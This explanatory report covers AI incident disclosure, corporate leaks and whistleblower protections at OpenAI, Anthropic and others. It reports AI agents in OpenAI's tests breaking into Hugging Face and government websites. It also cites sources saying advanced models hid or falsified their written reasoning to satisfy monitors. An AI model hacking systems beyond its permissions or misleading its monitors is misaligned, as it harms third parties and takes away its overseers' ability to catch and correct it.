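Altman also said that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was dealing with the most severe ones first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. That order makes sense for a company with a long backlog, but outsiders have to trust its ranking. OpenAI still took at least four weeks to disclose the Medicare breach, which Reuters thought might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

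### Redactions and unanswered questions

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 36 days after it accepted responsibility. It had presented some of the findings at a security conference earlier that month. The report is unusually frank for a company document. It contains a log of the agents' actions going back to 20 April, many timed to the minute, and describes chances that OpenAI missed.

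It also omits details. OpenAI calls one affected company "Organization 1" and describes the main model involved only as an internal research model, similar in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. In his letter of 9 September, Hawley complained, among other things, that OpenAI had "redacted many important details regarding this primary model". He sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI responded by pointing to its investigation and "detailed report", according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

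Hiding the name of Organization 1 seems harmless, because the agents had used a customer's leaked password there and OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to the organisation. Secrecy about the model is harder to assess. Rivals might learn something from the details of its training, but the same details could help explain why it attacked another company. OpenAI did disclose that it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, both of which were prominent in the breach. A Senate committee or a regulator could read the redacted details in confidence and judge whether they add anything important.

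A more serious omission is whether OpenAI knew of any similar incidents. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company after the Hugging Face breach to ask, and Ryan said it refused to answer, according to Nolan. On 10 August, Casar led dozens of members of Congress in requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), both companies supplied some information, but neither was as open as the members had asked. For example, OpenAI had not released the agents' logs.

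The dates make this worse for OpenAI. Its reply referred Casar to documents that appeared on 26 August, as Casar (2026) notes in a follow-up letter. So OpenAI replied at least two weeks after its security team recorded the Medicare breach, and no more than nine days before the public heard about the wiki. Refusing to answer isn't lying, but a congressman who followed Milgrom's advice and treated the silence as bad news would have been right.

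### OpenAI's new reporting rules

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, which it had promised after the wiki story. According to press coverage that an Australian official quoted in the tabled papers, OpenAI is to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", where it intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware.

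The Medicare breach shows how much the choice of track matters. If the 12-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, 13 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the framework would have put the breach on the slow track, where the company must report "as soon as possible" and decides for itself how long that is. The framework's fixed deadlines therefore cover the incidents in which no one outside the company is waiting to be told.

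Publishing these incidents more slowly is defensible for the security reasons already given, but there seems to be no separate, much shorter deadline for privately warning the victim. A company could promise, for example, to contact the owner of an affected system within two days of finding credible evidence, and to use a named contact instead of a general mailbox. Laws that set reporting deadlines mostly cover notices to regulators, which may not reach a small website or a foreign agency.

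OpenAI has also changed how it handles warnings internally. Its monitors are to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is drawing up rules on which behaviours employees must escalate and who decides whether to notify outsiders. This addresses the failure in May, when one team saw something that the people handling the July incident needed to know. Many of these measures were still in development when OpenAI described them in August, and outsiders can't easily check whether staff follow them.

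By September OpenAI was also urging Congress to make incident reporting compulsory for advanced AI, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI has an interest in such a rule, because a company that reports its failures while its competitors stay silent looks more dangerous than they do, even if it is only more honest. That disadvantage, which a common rule would remove, may be the best reason to doubt that voluntary frameworks will be enough.

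### Incidents missing from the table

The table can include only incidents that somebody revealed. If companies or their victims have kept others secret, the table makes voluntary reporting look better than it is.

A list made in 2026 of events in 2026 also understates the delays, because it misses events that companies haven't yet revealed, and some of the longest delays may not have ended yet. Suppose ten breaches happen in June, and companies reveal five of them after 30 days and the other five after 300. A list made in September would include only the first five and give an average delay of 30 days, when the true average is 165.

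The table also can't be used to rank the companies because, as with whistleblowing hotlines, a low count doesn't prove that a company has few problems. OpenAI accounts for four of the seven rows, but it also searched billions of old runs after the Hugging Face breach. A developer that never searched its records might have no rows.

The known incidents give some idea of which kinds are likely to go unreported. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruders within days, while Services Australia noticed nothing. The researchers could link DseWiki to OpenAI partly because the agents had posted in public under names such as "OpenAIResearcher". If an agent read a few files on a poorly monitored server and posted nothing, the public would probably never learn of it unless the developer found and reported the incident. Some incidents may already have left traces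 that nobody can connect to a company. Transluce found further rogue activity aimed at the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

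## What leaks have revealed and what harm they have done

Outsiders uncovered several of the 2026 incidents from traces that AI agents had left on other people's computers. Other company secrets have come out when an insider passed on a document or someone mishandled a file. The public benefit and harm from these leaks depend heavily on the kind of information that got out.

### Model weights: LLaMA

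Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper on the models' design and training data, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then people had shared them widely over file-sharing networks.

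The leak revealed little about how LLaMA worked, because Meta had already published that, but it let anyone run the model. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and hobbyists and academics whom Meta had not approved began to experiment with the model.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warning that the company's leaked LLaMA model could be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. There is little evidence that this happened. The Washington Post reported that month that people had built sexual chatbots on LLaMA, some of which played out violent fantasies. But WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals that summer for writing fraudulent emails, reportedly ran on GPT-J, which its developers had released openly in 2021. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some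 at military institutes, had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model.

Those researchers may not have needed the leak. On 18 July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a better model, and allowed most businesses to use it. People without Meta's approval therefore depended on the leak for only 137 days, and it is hard to blame the leak for anything they did with a Llama model after that. Meta kept releasing weights through Llama 4 in 2025. It may have planned to do so anyway, but it probably would not have given away a better model if the leak had badly damaged its business.

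The LLaMA leak doesn't show that leaked weights are generally harmless. The model was weak by current standards, and criminals already had alternatives. Leaked weights from a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks might do much more damage.

### Google's memo and GPT-4's design

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo that someone had shared anonymously on a public chat server. Its author, whom Bloomberg later identified as the engineer Luke Sernau, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. His main evidence was the burst of cheap experiments that followed the LLaMA leak.

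The memo gave the public a well-argued view from inside a company that was investing heavily in closed models. Many readers took it as Google's own view, although SemiAnalysis had said it was one researcher's opinion. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, later confirmed the memo was genuine and said he disagreed with its conclusions. Competitors learned that at least one Google engineer was worried, which probably did Google little harm.

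The reports on GPT-4's design contained more technical detail, but outsiders had no document to check. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. In July SemiAnalysis described 16 "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which process each token) with about 111 billion parameters each. The two accounts differ on the number of experts but give almost the same total, about 1.8 trillion parameters. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because both could have come from the same source. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same figure in March 2024 for OpenAI's most advanced model, but OpenAI never confirmed it.

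The reports let researchers estimate how much computing power went into training GPT-4. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. SemiAnalysis reported about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is useful for studying the industry and for setting legal thresholds based on computing power.

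Rivals could in principle have gained more from the leak. But Mistral's release of a prominent mixture-of-experts model in December 2023 is poor evidence that it helped a competitor, because Google had published research on the technique years before.

### Two accidents at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed internal information twice in five days. The first time, it left close to 3,000 unpublished files readable by anyone who knew how to query its website's storage system. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), the system made files public unless staff marked them private. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that didn't involve its core infrastructure or customer data.

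One leaked document was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model that selected customers were already testing. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that models like it would find and exploit security flaws faster than defenders could keep up.

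The public therefore learned of a serious risk earlier than Anthropic had intended. But the file was laid out as a web page with a publication date, so the company probably meant to publish much of this anyway. The draft described a cautious release that would give defenders a head start, which broadly matches what Anthropic then told Fortune. It contains no sign that the company was hiding the danger behind a reassuring public statement. Nobody appears to have shown that the exposure helped an attacker, and news that a model is good at hacking is of little use to someone without access to it.

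The second exposure involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The company published a software package that accidentally included a file people could use to reconstruct the tool's source code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou reported it on 31 March, and copies spread within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The code ran to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic withdrew the package.

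Those copies contained the software around the model, not the model's weights. Programmers could study how a successful coding tool worked and look for unreleased features, which also interested competitors. BeyondMachines describes one feature, "Undercover Mode", that kept Claude from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic's staff used it on public software projects. This isn't evidence of a safety problem. Anthropic said no customer data had leaked. The code may have had commercial value to rivals, but nobody outside those companies can easily measure how much they used it.

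Together, the accidents are some evidence about Anthropic's security. BeyondMachines adds that users had found a similar exposure in an earlier version of Claude Code in February 2025. A repeated packaging mistake is a reason to ask how carefully the company protects more valuable secrets, but it isn't enough to tell, because a model's weights should be protected very differently from a website's files.

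### Anthropic's draft bill

The leak with the clearest public benefit concerned lobbying. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed it the same day. The draft was last edited on 29 September, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), so Anthropic had time to take the summer's incidents with AI agents into account.

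The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the department showed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. In exchange, federal law would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

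Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as "present or impending".

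Bullock also called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier developers had offered and better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. The draft would also have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But distrust of the federal government is a poor argument for giving that government sole control over when to stop a model. Wiblin suggested also letting state attorneys general petition the court, which would keep the judge without depending on one department.

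The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In its policy framework that month, it said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, argued that the draft failed this test and was weaker in places than existing state laws (quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

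Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft expressed ideas the company had advocated for months and left out some things it wanted. His reply is partly convincing, since the framework was public and Bores said the bill closely matched it. The leak seems to have revealed what Anthropic would settle for in private rather than an entirely different policy. That was still useful to know, because lawmakers could have treated the draft as the most a safety-minded company would accept.

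Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his promise to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said that Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. He offered only further discussion of the court's standard of proof and the casualty threshold. Wiblin noted that the promised rewrite would still not let states halt a model themselves.

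On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation that went considerably further. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Both provisions addressed major criticisms of the leaked draft.

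The backlash probably contributed, but it wasn't the only pressure. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had also called for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Anthropic may simply have been following Congress. An outline also commits a company to less than a bill does, and lawmakers can't tell from it what Anthropic would concede in negotiations.

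The leak embarrassed Anthropic and may have weakened its bargaining position. Companies and lawmakers need some privacy to try out wording. But the stronger reasons for secrecy don't apply to a proposed law, because it can't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model.

### How journalists handle leaked material

Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, reporters should weigh the public's need for information against the harm of publishing it, and consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. Fortune's handling of the Mythos files is one example. Fortune asked a Cambridge security researcher to assess the material and told Anthropic about the exposure, and Anthropic closed off access before the articles appeared. Fortune also mentioned a file about an employee's parental leave without naming the employee.

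Shou, by contrast, announced the Claude Code exposure on X while the files were still available. *Inside Claude Code* says he also published the decoded code. Warning Anthropic first would have done the public very little harm, since the code revealed no urgent danger. Even Fortune's care may not have kept the Mythos drafts private, as they apparently surfaced online the next day.

Contacting the company also improves accuracy. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model and explained where the drafts came from. The drafts could still confuse readers because they used two names, Mythos and Capybara. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they were two versions of the same post, differing only in the name. Anthropic had evidently been choosing between two names for one model.

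Publishing a whole document lets specialists correct one another. Several critics of the draft bill said it would stop states from suspending a dangerous model. Wiblin found that the relevant clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so the draft would have left states that power. The clause still suggests what Anthropic intended, but readers needed the full text to see that the draft would have had a different effect. Later summaries can also introduce errors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* said the bill "only kicks in" when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, but that threshold applied to blocking a model, not to the duties to test and disclose.

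Readers have much less evidence for judging a story when its sources are unnamed. The same article summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that executives would put profit before safety. So many sources make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the concern. But readers can't tell how typical these employees were or which decisions they had seen.

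Companies could correct many misleading leaks by supplying the missing context, but if a company denied every false report about its models, its silence about a true one would amount to confirmation. Never commenting avoids this but lets errors persist. OpenAI has therefore left the public with an unconfirmed figure for GPT-4's size that people often repeat as fact.

### What leaks cost companies

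Companies argue that leaks help rivals and hostile states. That danger is real, although the most serious documented case involved secret copying rather than publication. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in 2026. A company can reasonably watch for large downloads of such files, but the case is a poor guide to the harm done by a leaked policy draft.

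Nobody has shown that the published leaks described here gave a rival or a foreign government a comparable benefit. This is only limited reassurance, because a competitor that learned something useful from Claude Code's source would have no reason to announce it.

There is better evidence that the fear of leaks makes companies share less internally. In leaked remarks from January 2025, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that he would no longer discuss some subjects at company meetings because what he said there kept leaking. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about new models to approved staff, who could discuss one project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. The newspaper attributed these restrictions mainly to fear of corporate espionage, so leaks to the press don't fully explain them.

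Such restrictions can make a company less safe, because staff may miss a problem when they don't know what another team has seen. This happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. A leak investigation can have a similar effect if employees conclude that discussing a risk widely will make them suspects. OpenAI apparently dismissed three safety researchers after investigating the leak about its Astra model.

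This harm is easiest to justify when a leak shows that a company said one thing publicly and did another. The draft bill partly showed this, and so did the exit agreements that leaked from OpenAI in 2024. In both cases people could compare a document with the company's public position and press the company to change a specific policy. GPT-4's parameter count and Claude Code's source gave them nothing similar to act on, so even a modest loss of trust inside the company could outweigh the benefit. Someone deciding whether to leak a document could ask what readers could do with it, and whether a regulator or board member could do the same without it becoming public.

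## Employees who have spoken out

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. AI companies pay researchers largely in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, after an agreed period of work. Employers rarely threaten to take vested equity back, and a California employment lawyer told Vox that doing so was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

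### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign papers that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed broke it, according to a passage from Vox that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

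Secrecy made the agreement more effective. Outsiders could see that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI, but they couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or bound by a contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, putting his vested equity at risk. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to keep the right to say it. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could criticise the company's judgment but not publish its secrets.

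Vox revealed the exit agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it but should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post alongside Vox's reporting. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Senior executives had signed off on the agreements, as Gizmodo reported, and Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 that let the company take equity back.

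Altman could have signed without noticing the clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but the documents give his claim some support.

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises, except where it had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo therefore apparently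 kept his equity.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as "a majority" of past employees. The exception for people with mutual non-disparagement agreements may have mattered more than its size suggests, because senior staff are the most likely to have negotiated one and probably knew the most. OpenAI also had leverage over former staff because they could sell their shares mainly in sales that the company organised, and it decided who could take part. In June 2024 it promised to treat current and former employees alike.

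This case has the clearest evidence and result of any in which AI employees spoke out. Documents showed what OpenAI had done, and the company could fix it by changing a contract. The public learned nothing new about the danger of any model, but former employees could now discuss such dangers at less risk.

### A memo to the board

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what information.

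Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or its most important methods. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

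The alleged leak was a different document. According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner had written some ideas about future safety and security measures and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that staff often shared documents this way. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the company had already published a similar timeline.

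OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer. In July 2024 the company told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him for warning its board, which is about as proper a channel as an employee can use, while OpenAI says it fired him for giving an internal document to outsiders. These accounts may both be partly true, since a company can enforce a rule against someone who has annoyed its leaders and ignore the same behaviour in others. An investigator would need OpenAI's records to check whether colleagues who shared similar documents kept their jobs.

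It's hard to identify any change OpenAI made because of the memo, although a company has good reason not to publicize security improvements. Two months after losing his job, Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI. He used its ideas to start a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) valued at $1.5 billion. Few dismissed employees can expect anything similar, so his case is a poor guide to what usually happens to employees who speak out.

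### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, by VentureBeat's count. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

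The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
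2. It would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It would let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The letter's fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, but the signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information that would not, such as internal discussions, or safety measures that give no competitive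 advantage.

Saunders' distinction protects a company's research without letting it hide a failed safety test. But it doesn't address descriptions of unfixed holes in safeguards, which may be very useful to an attacker even if they are useless to a rival. The signatories asked people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which leaves each employee to judge what is necessary. A company could reasonably want a firmer rule for dangerous details.

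The signatories described no specific incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo telling the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, but readers had little evidence to check his claim against. That was partly the signatories' point, since they were asking for permission to say more. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It had also met most of the first request two weeks earlier by withdrawing its exit agreements.

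In July the Washington Post published a more specific complaint. Employees said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet its own deadline for launching the model in May 2024. Only someone inside the company could have known how rushed the tests were, since the launch date and published results didn't show it.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and wrote to its chair on 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. According to the Washington Post, they wrote that employees needed the company's consent to give federal authorities confidential information and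 had to give up any reward for doing so.

This allegation was more serious than the one about public criticism, because a regulator can protect a company's secrets while it investigates, which removes the main excuse for stopping a report. KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the agreements illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but that is an advocate's claim rather than a finding. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already changed its exit papers.

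Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against such contracts for over a decade, obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, for the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI, and for every request since 2023 from an employee who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. The last question was well chosen, but an answer of "none" would have been hard to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to disclose or might have been afraid to ask.

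The whistleblowers stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what consequences they faced for filing the complaint. Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May. The complaint and the open letter, both of which he cited, probably helped persuade him.

### A disputed dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. In the preceding weeks she had objected to the planned launch of "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger protection for whistleblowers, point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will decide for themselves why it happened.

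The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that she was dismissed for objecting. If 400 of a company's 4,000 employees object to some decision each year, and the company dismisses 2% of its staff annually for unrelated reasons, it would by coincidence dismiss about eight objectors within a year of their objections and about one within six weeks. An investigator would want to know whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections and how OpenAI had treated others accused of the same thing. Only the company, the people involved and perhaps a court will see most of that evidence.

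### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning because neither company was behaving responsibly. He had no dispute with his employer over pay or dismissal.

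He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that could improve itself, and wrote that the people doing so sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the danger. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it, but felt they had to build self-improving AI first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

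Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

His strongest evidence was about how models improve, which he had watched as a pre-training researcher, and what colleagues said in private. He claimed that many executives chose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press while admitting greater fear to one another. He had less evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. Whistleblower laws and hotlines mostly deal with things that have already happened,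 rather than predictions like this.

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, which allowed several more years than Coxon had. His reply was a useful check on Coxon because he was more senior, still at the company, and working directly on the problem. However, the two may share a mistake, particularly if they have worked among people who think alike.

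Anthropic didn't dispute the forecast. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the company said it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases. Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views, and politicians who rarely discussed AI called for new rules.

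How much Coxon changed is uncertain. Within a week, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had told Fortune that taking OpenAI public in 2026 would be inadvisable. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. The Hugging Face breach had alarmed people for weeks before he resigned, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before the resignation. Coxon probably brought the subject to a much larger audience when the companies were already shifting their positions.

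### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer thought their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), relies on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had struggled to control these models in tests and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

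The most important technical claim was about monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the companies were losing one of their main ways to catch a misbehaving model.

Readers can't question an unnamed source, but they can ask which of the source's claims someone else could check. Both companies have published mathematical results from their unreleased models, which gives the public some evidence that the models are powerful. An outside evaluator with access could test whether the models hide their reasoning. The claim that executives will put profits before safety is a judgment about what they will do, so nobody can test it in the same way.

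Mills's report is decent evidence that a serious internal debate existed, but weak evidence about which side most employees took. Two dozen people would be about 0.6% of the roughly 4,000 employees OpenAI alone had in 2025, and Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. People who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that the models were hard to control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, which supports Anthropic's point that not releasing a model isn't enough to make it safe.

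Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A congressional committee could hear from them in private and ask each witness what they had personally seen. That would fix the report's main weakness without forcing anyone to speak publicly under their own name.

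### Where employees can report

Several of these employees might have preferred a good internal channel to a journalist. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy appeared in October 2024, only after the exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC had become public. The company's anonymous hotline takes reports about AI safety as well as breaches of the law. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. California has since required large developers to give staff an anonymous channel.

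Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 described a narrower system. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, if they thought the company was breaking it. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. The company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had acknowledged that some former employees had signed such agreements, and he said they were free to speak.

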